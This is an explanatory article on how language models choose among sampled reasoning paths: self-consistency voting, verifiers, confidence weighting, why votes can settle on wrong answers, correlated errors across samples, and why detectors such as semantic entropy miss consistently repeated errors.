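# Agreement, verification and overconfidence when language models choose among sampled reasoning paths

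## How a model samples several solutions and picks one

Large language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Developers use this variation by having a model solve a problem ten or a hundred times, then applying a selection rule to choose one final answer. The rule may pick the most common answer, compare confidence scores or use a second model to check the work. These rules can't use the correct answer, so they rely on indirect signs of correctness, which sometimes favor a wrong answer.

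A reasoning path is one complete attempt at a question, including the written steps and the final answer. After training, a model can use extra computation on a question by sampling many paths side by side or by lengthening a single path. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) calls the first method parallel scaling and the second sequential scaling.

### Reasoning paths and why they differ

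The written steps come from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before a question so that the model would write out intermediate steps before answering. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example before the question gave only an answer, but when the example included its working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, including the working in the examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models.

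A model writes such a path one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the effect of temperature (T) with four candidate tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2. Greedy decoding always takes the top candidate, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it picks a different token more than a third of the time. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a small early difference can change the rest of the solution.

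Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation arises because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can flip the choice when the top two scores nearly tie. This matters little for selection rules, because they need variety and developers get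 it by sampling, usually at temperatures between about 0.5 and 1.

### Self-consistency

The simplest selection rule is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it under the name self-consistency. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Prompt one model to reason step by step.
2. Sample m reasoning paths independently, at a temperature above zero.
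3. Extract the final answer from each path. The original program looked for the text after "The answer is".
4. Set the reasoning aside and count how often each answer occurs.
5. Return the most frequent one.

As a formula, with aᵢ for the final answer of path i:

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The term 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 when path i gives the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the vote count for a.

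In one of the paper's problems, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40, which fails to subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled paths gave the correct answer, 25. If ten samples returned 25 four times, 40 three times, 45 twice and 35 once, the vote would select 25. That is the plurality, or most frequent, answer, and its agreement share is 4/10, or 0.4. Much of the literature calls this method "majority voting", although the winner does not need a majority.

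Counting matching answers only works when a program can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a variant for free-form text called Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model assesses the answers' consistency instead of a program counting matches.

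Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models, one of them in two versions. They sampled 40 reasoning paths per question, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with a single greedy chain of thought. The table gives some of their accuracies in percent, greedy first and self-consistency second.

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | StrategyQA (commonsense) |
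|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 |

These models are old, so their absolute scores matter only as history. The method added almost 18 points on GSM8K for the two strongest systems, without any training or extra data. It did little on tasks where the model hardly ever produced a correct answer. For example, UL2 scored zero with and without the vote when asked to join the last letters of four words. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten paths.

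A comparison on LaMDA suggests that the benefit comes from variety in the reasoning rather than from voting itself. Taking a vote over 40 greedy decodings, each with the prompt's examples in a different order, raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while a vote over 40 sampled reasoning paths raised it to 27.7%. The researchers also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the sampled answers agreed, and they proposed using low agreement as a warning sign. This correlation doesn't establish whether 80% agreement means an 80% chance of being right.

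The method assumes that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, end at the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. If that holds, the model need not be right most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right on only 30% of its paths. If the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and with enough samples the right answer wins almost every time. But if a single wrong answer gets 40%, the vote settles on that one, and more samples make this more likely. The outcome depends on whether the right answer is more common than any wrong answer, and the vote counts cannot show which answer is right. Extra votes can therefore make results worse on hard questions even as they help on easy ones, which is why *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) considers whether to vote at all.

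### Rules that use more than the count

Best-of-N replaces the count with a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate solution without knowing the true answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI established this approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a generator model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 candidates and the one with the highest score became the answer. This improved results about as much as using a model thirty times the size. The labels were flawed because solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*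 (2026) mentions later kinds of verifier, including models that reason in writing before they score, tournaments between pairs of solutions, and generated test cases. Any imperfect verifier can approve a wrong solution, and more candidates give it more chances to do so.

A vote can also use the verifier's scores as weights. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, add up scores where self-consistency adds up ones:

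â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · f(q, rᵢ, aᵢ)

Here q is the question, rᵢ is the reasoning in path i, and f is the verifier's probability that the path leads to the correct answer. In one example, Mark pays $5,400 for packs of cards and finds cards worth $6,500, so his profit is $1,100. The plain vote gave 6,500, based on reasoning that left out the cost of the packs. The verifier scored a path to 6,500 at 62.3% and a path to 1,100 at 91.2%. If four paths had given 6,500 and three had given 1,100, with those scores, the wrong answer would have won the plain vote by four to three, but the correct answer would have won the weighted vote by 2.74 to 2.49.

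The same study compared voting, the verifier alone and the weighted vote on GSM8K, with 100 paths per question. They scored 80.0%, 65.9% and 82.3% for code-davinci-002, and 21.3%, 27.0% and 30.6% for davinci, a much weaker model. The weighted vote scored highest for both models, while the verifier alone beat voting only for davinci. "Step-aware" in the title refers to training labels for individual steps, which help the verifier locate where a path goes wrong.

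Weights can come from the generator too. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, extract a confidence score cᵢ for each path and convert the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T), then â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · wᵢ

This T is separate from the sampling temperature. A very large value makes all weights equal, which gives the same result as a plain vote, and a value near zero selects the answer from the most confident path. The researchers tried several confidence scores. One was the average probability of the tokens in the path, and another was a rating from 0 to 100 that the model wrote. For a third, P(True), they prompted the model to mark its own answer 0 or 1 and used the probability it gave to 1. P(True) worked best, and across nine models and four datasets, ten samples weighted this way matched the accuracy of 18.6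 samples under a plain vote. Newer scores are based on parts of a path, such as its least confident stretches or its final tokens.

The plain vote is still the most widely used way to choose among parallel samples, according to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026). The choice of rule depends on the task. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend consensus where a program can match answers reliably, and best-of-N where candidates are easy to rank. Some systems use different rules at different stages. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses*, which describes a system for abstract puzzles, a language model reads all the sampled findings together, including the dissenting ones. Later, the system samples candidate solutions and tests them by running them on the puzzle's own training examples.

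### Measures

A selected answer can be wrong because no sample was correct, or because the selection rule missed a correct one. Coverage measures how often at least one sample is correct, and the other measures describe the signals used to choose among samples.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Probability that at least one sampled answer is correct | Five independent samples, each right with probability 0.3: 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 |
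| True-accept rate | Probability that a verifier accepts a correct candidate | It accepts 90 of 100 correct ones: 0.90 |
| False-accept rate | Probability that it accepts a wrong candidate | It accepts 20 of 100 wrong ones: 0.20 |
| Precision of acceptance | Fraction of accepted answers that are correct | In the same 200 candidates: 90 / 110 = 0.82 |
| Calibration error | Average gap between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers | Half the answers carry 0.9 and 70% are right, half carry 0.6 and 60% are right: (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1 |
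| AUROC | Probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is chance | Correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3: 3 of 4 pairs in order, 0.75 |

In the calibration example, the answers that carry 0.9 show overconfidence, because their confidence exceeds the rate at which they are right.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, can far exceed the fraction for which a selection method picks a correct answer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that coverage equals the average chance of at least one success per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000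 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from voting or reward models (trained scorers) on the same samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. When a proof checker or a suite of software tests can check every candidate, most of the gap between coverage and selection disappears. On a benchmark of real software issues, making 250 attempts raised the share that another model solved from 15.9% to 56%.

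Calibration error and AUROC measure different things, and a signal can do well on one but not the other. It can also do well on both and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every easy answer and 0.05 to every hard one. Its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC over the whole set of questions would be excellent, because most pairs compare an answer to an easy question with an answer to a hard one. But all the answers to any one question have the same confidence, so it can't be used to choose among them. The researchers therefore counted only pairs of answers to the same question. In their experiments, a yes-or-no self-rating had the lowest calibration error of the methods they tried, 0.005 after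 rescaling, but ranked the correct answer higher in only 52.2% of pairs. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.030 and ranked the correct answer higher in 62.3% of pairs, which is still not very far from the 50% expected by chance.

### Two meanings of a verifier's agreement

A report that a verifier "agreed" with an answer can refer to either of two procedures. In judging, the verifier reads the question and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The verifiers in Cobbe et al. and Li et al. work this way. In re-solving, the verifier gets only the question, works out its own answer, and "agrees" if it matches the proposed solution's final answer.

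The path that put Henry's stops 40 miles apart contains one subtraction, which is correct, so a judge that mostly checks arithmetic might accept it. A verifier that solves the problem afresh will get 40 only if it makes a mistake with the same result. If it gets 25, it also supplies a new candidate, which a judge that simply rejects the path does not. But re-solving requires a verifier that can do the problem, and judging may require less ability. Cobbe and colleagues found that verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of a thorough check.

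The accept rates mean different things for a judge and a re-solver. A judge's false-accept rate is how often it misses errors in the solutions it reads. A re-solver's true-accept rate is its accuracy on the problems that the generator got right, and its false-accept rate is the chance that it reaches the same wrong answer as the generator. That chance is small if wrong answers vary widely, but it can be large if both models misread the question in the same way.

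## Why a vote can settle on a wrong answer

Each time a model samples a reasoning path for a question, it reaches each possible answer with a fixed probability. In a small sample, an unlikely answer can win the vote by luck. As the number of samples grows, the vote shares approach the underlying probabilities, and the vote returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Convergence on the most probable answer

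Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove that a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the model's most probable answer. They compare that answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the most probable answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the difference between the two probabilities, which is positive, so by the law of large numbers the chance that the total is below zero approaches zero as samples are added. There are finitely many rivals, so the chance that any of them wins also approaches zero, whether or not the most probable answer is correct.

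A model might be right 30% of the time on each of two questions. If a particular wrong answer comes up 45% of the time on the first, voting accuracy on that question tends to 0 as the number of samples grows. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time on the second, voting accuracy there tends to 1. A single sample is equally accurate on both. As *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out, this means an evaluator generally can't work out how accurate a vote would be from a log that records only whether each sample was correct. The log also has to show which wrong answers match.

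Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call plurality voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer, and bound how fast the amplification works. If the leading answer has probability u and another answer has probability v, the chance that the other answer wins a vote over b samples is at most:

(1 − (√u − √v)²)ᵇ

If each sample has a 45% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, the correct answer's chance of winning the vote is at most 22% after 100 samples and about 1% after 300. If there are instead seven wrong answers with a 10% chance each, adding the bounds for all seven shows that the chance of a wrong result after 100 samples is at most 3%.

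A vote needs many more samples when the two most probable answers have similar probabilities. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a cruder bound that uses only the gap γ between those two probabilities. With K samples and m possible answers, the vote returns the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)·exp(−Kγ²/2). Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that this dependence on the squared gap is unavoidable in the worst case.

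Voting accuracy on a test has a ceiling equal to the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this ceiling on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, using 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising to 88%. More than half of the model's samples were correct on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the vote's successes came on problems the model usually got wrong, where the wrong answers were varied enough that the correct one still received the most votes.

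Most wrong votes may occur when none of the samples is correct. When Li and Long took nine samples per problem on MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini's vote was wrong 28.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's was wrong 27.2% of the time. For each model, the correct answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote on only 6.6% of problems. In the other wrong votes, none of the nine samples was correct.

### Why accuracy over a whole test can rise and then fall

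*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that the accuracy of self-consistency "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. This is roughly true for questions whose most probable answer is correct, which Chen and colleagues call easy. They call a question hard if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. Extra samples raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, so the effect on a whole test depends on the proportion of each and on how quickly accuracy changes in each group.

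Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model solves 60% of the questions with probability 0.85 per sample and the other 40% with probability 0.4. With an odd number of samples, the vote is right when more than half of them are, which gives these accuracies in percent:

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 35.2 | 70.4 |
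| 5 | 97.3 | 31.7 | 71.1 |
| 7 | 98.8 | 29.0 | 70.9 |
| 21 | over 99.9 | 17.4 | 67.0 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 60.0 |

Accuracy peaks at five samples. By 21 samples the vote does no better than a single sample, and after that it does worse.

The peak arises because the easy questions run out of room for improvement first. Two extra samples can change the result only if the vote was nearly tied, and near-ties become rare much sooner at 0.85 than at 0.4. For a question that the model solves with probability p, going from K samples to K + 2 (with K odd) changes the vote's accuracy by:

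C(K, (K+1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2) · (2p − 1)

Here C(K, (K+1)/2) is the number of ways to choose (K+1)/2 of the K samples. The last factor is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The middle factor determines how fast the change shrinks as K grows. It shrinks faster for the easy questions, where p(1 − p) is 0.1275, than for the hard ones, where it is 0.24. When the number of samples rises from three to five, gains on the easy questions add 2.0 points to the test's overall accuracy and losses on the hard ones subtract 1.4. When it rises from five to seven, the gains add only 0.9 points and the losses subtract 1.1. A formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the best number of samples gives 5.2 here, consistent with the table.

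With other mixes of easy and hard questions, accuracy can fall at first and then rise as the model samples more answers. This happens when the model solves easy questions with probability 0.65 and hard ones with probability 0.1, provided the test has enough hard questions. Accuracy on the hard questions soon drops close to zero, while accuracy on the easy ones is still rising.

The same paper reports this rise and fall on real questions. GPT-3.5 had to give one of four verdicts, such as "supported" or "not enough evidence", on each of the 500 claims in a set called AVERITEC. As the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, voting accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy climbed steadily on the easy questions and dropped steadily on the hard ones. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model,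 but the argument applies to any model that finds some questions easy and others hard.

### How often voting makes a question worse

Voting can do harm on many questions even when average accuracy stays flat or rises. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted such questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite, two small models that don't produce the long hidden reasoning of newer systems. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7, with the same prompt template.

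For each question, Bahuguna estimated the expected accuracy of a vote over N samples by drawing many subsets of N recorded answers. A question "backfires" if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample. Bahuguna excluded samples with no readable answer, about 1% of the total, before the vote.

Bahuguna formed the hypotheses using 47 exploratory questions, then publicly fixed the predictions and pass marks before analysing the other 151. The main prediction was that voting would backfire on at least 33% of questions for both models. The other three concerned agreement and token entropy as warning signs, and these signals didn't identify the questions on which to avoid voting. All four predictions passed, the first by a wide margin. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

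| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire rate, 151 held-out questions | 60.3% [53.0, 68.2] | 65.6% [58.3, 73.5] |
| Backfire rate, all 198 questions | 56.6% [49.5, 63.6] | 65.7% [59.1, 71.7] |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

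Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, the model is right 15% of the time on six of them, and a wrong answer is the most common one, so voting lowers accuracy on each from 15% to 0. On the other four, the model is right 60% of the time, and voting raises accuracy on each to 100%. Average accuracy across the ten questions rises from 33% to 40%.

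Voting can also raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. When a wrong answer is the most common, the vote loses whatever accuracy the question had, which must be below 50 points because the correct answer had less than half of the samples. With four options, the correct answer can win with barely more than a quarter of the samples, for a gain of nearly 75 points. The largest changes that Bahuguna observed come close to both limits.

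The backfire rate counts a question whose accuracy drops from 2% to 0 the same as one that drops from 47% to 0, so it is easy to overinterpret. It also depends heavily on how hard the test is. Whenever the 64-sample vote is wrong, voting has lowered accuracy on that question, unless the model never gave the correct answer. The votes were wrong on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so backfire rates not far below those figures were to be expected. The rates do show that on most of the questions the vote got wrong, the model gave the correct answer in at least one sample.

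Knowing which questions not to put to a vote could improve accuracy. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question, using the true answers, would beat single-sample accuracy by 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Plain voting gained about 3 and 4 points, respectively.

These results come from one benchmark, and its wrong options were designed to be plausible, which makes a popular wrong answer more likely. Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's results are better evidence. On the 151 held-out questions, which were harder than the exploratory ones, Qwen's average was 0.318 with one sample and still 0.318 with 64.

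Bahuguna's data also show that a mixture of easy and hard questions can, but does not always, make accuracy rise and then fall as the vote grows. The test contained such a mixture. Single-sample accuracy varied across questions about 25 times as much for Qwen, and 17 times as much for Llama, as it would if every question were equally difficult. But on the held-out questions, average accuracy stayed within about half a point across vote sizes and never showed the fall. Gains on some questions and losses on others can nearly cancel at every vote size.

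### Newer and larger models

Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment on three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, but couldn't on a small budget through a hosted service. One model was unavailable. Another, Qwen3.5-9B, used all 4,096 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and gave no answer. Other researchers have since tested related questions on stronger models.

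*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses published data from the GPT-4.1 family, with each vote taken over 50 samples. On GPQA Diamond, using a prompt without worked examples, the plurality answer was wrong in 52.0% of votes for GPT-4.1, 48.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and 59.8% for GPT-4.1-nano. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the figures were 83.3%, 69.4% and 77.1%. GPT-4.1, the largest model, was wrong more often than GPT-4.1-mini on both tests. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, they found the split that Chen and colleagues describe. On GPQA questions that GPT-4.1-nano answered correctly about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points.

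Reasoning reduces the number of questions at risk of a wrong vote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. Each configuration answered every question in five benchmarks eight times. The paper defines the "danger zone" as the share of questions on which fewer than half of the usable samples are correct. On GPQA Diamond, switching reasoning on cut this share from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaged over both sizes and all five benchmarks, it fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

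Voting doesn't backfire on every question in the danger zone. Some are questions that the model never gets right, which voting can't make worse, and on others the correct answer wins with less than half of the samples. Those wins may be rarer with reasoning on, because the remaining wrong answers coincide more often. Across the eight model configurations that Althoubi tested, including models from two other families, the vote was right on 9.8% of danger-zone questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but too few questions qualified to establish that difference firmly. When a model got most of its samples right, voting spoiled the result at most 0.2% of the time in every test.

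Voting still helped on average, though strong models had less room to improve. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which started at about 95% or 96%, and 3.5 points for the others, which started between 84% and 90%. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors.

None of these studies measured Bahuguna's backfire rate on a frontier reasoning model. The closest evidence that Bahuguna cites is a test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Both models were right about nine times in ten, but most of their errors persisted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Because the test didn't resample the same prompt, it can't show how often a vote would have backfired.

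## Why samples from one model repeat the same error

Samples from one model are separate random draws, but they all come from the same weights and usually from the same prompt. If training left the model with a misconception relevant to a question, most of the samples will contain it. Ten matching answers from one model are therefore weaker evidence than ten matching answers from independent sources.

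### What shared causes do to a vote

The standard argument for majority voting over runs assumes independent errors. If each run is independently wrong with probability 0.3, the majority of fifty runs is wrong less than 2% of the time. Repeated runs did not behave this way in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which studies language models that vote on behalf of people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters with the highest error rate, using five runs gave statistically the same error as using one.

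Statisticians describe the loss as a smaller effective number of votes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples, N samples are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as 2.6 independent votes. As the number of attempts grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters count as only about ten independent ones.

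This correlation appears across questions, even though samples on a single question don't influence one another. If one sample gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard for the model, so the next sample will probably get it wrong too. In the earlier example, the model solves 60% of a test's questions with probability 0.85 per sample and the other 40% with probability 0.4. The correlation is 0.22, so any number of samples is equivalent to at most about 4.5 independent votes.

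The effective number measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the vote is right. In the example, a large vote still fails on the 40% of questions that are hard. But *Odds Law* shows that even with correlated samples, a vote between right and wrong converges on the right answer, though more slowly, as long as shared causes never push the model's accuracy on a question below one half.

Samples can repeat an error even when they are given different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* concludes that assigning strategies such as "small cases first" and "work backwards" to different attempts doesn't work. Many errors also persisted across prompts in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. Ding counted a GPT-4.1 result as confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples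 agreed and at most 30% were right. On 28% of the GPQA Diamond questions, every participant who ran the question got such a result. Usually only two or three participants had run each of these questions, and some of the questions may have a faulty answer key, but chance in the sampling can't explain so many repeats.

Current models still repeat their errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-6.1 to click on a described element in a screenshot. A second call to GPT-6.1 exposed only 17% of the misses. A cheaper, different model exposed 61%, though it also flagged more clicks overall.

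### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent errors" for errors that a model repeats every time. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. A program checked whether the two answers in each pair implied each other, so that different wordings of one answer would count as the same. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, and classed every other error as inconsistent.

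Which of the two groups an error falls into depends partly on chance. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 per sample appears in all 15 samples only 46% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.99 does so 86% of the time. A lower temperature or fewer samples would also move more errors into the self-consistent group.

Tan and colleagues compared nine models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so these made up a growing share of the total. The models are old and the questions mostly test recall, so the trend may not hold for long reasoning.

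### Why detectors miss them

One common way to detect errors is to measure how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group.
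3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

The formula is:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) · ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The full method computes it from token probabilities, while a simpler version uses the fraction of samples with that meaning and performs about as well. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant in six of ten samples and a similar but wrong one in the other four. The semantic entropy is then −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67. If all ten samples name the same variant, the entropy is 0, even if that variant is wrong.

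Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, and warned that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, its AUROC for detecting errors of any kind was 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They took this as a sign that arbitrary errors were a large part of all errors. That argument is weaker for larger models if self-consistent errors make up a larger share of their mistakes.

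Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and other detectors on each type of error separately, using equal numbers of wrong answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
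| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model's probe | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, with a second model's probe | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its poor result on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can at best tie, and any correct answer that varies at all across samples looks less reliable than the errors. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5, apart from noise in the sampling and grouping. Across four models and both datasets, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

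A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. It did better than the other detectors, but it also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors, so these errors are hard to distinguish from correct answers even using the activations.

Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so Tan and colleagues tried adding a second model, which helped. They had it read the first model's answer, trained another probe on its activations, and averaged the two probes' scores with weights tuned on validation data. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the score from the smaller model's activations. The method takes only one pass through the second model, but it needs labelled examples and access to the models' internals.

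### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may coincide more often. Althoubi tested this on the same Qwen3 samples, drawn from identical weights with reasoning on and off. For a question with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the collision index is:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

C is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose a model attempts the problem of Henry's bike trip eight times and gives the correct answer, 25, in two samples, but answers 40 in four and 45 in the other two. Six samples are wrong, so C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47, and the vote returns 40. If the six wrong samples had all given different answers, C would be 0 and the vote would return 25, even though only two samples gave that answer.

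Althoubi averaged the index over questions with at least two wrong samples. The table shows this average with reasoning off and then on. AMC is another American mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
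| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

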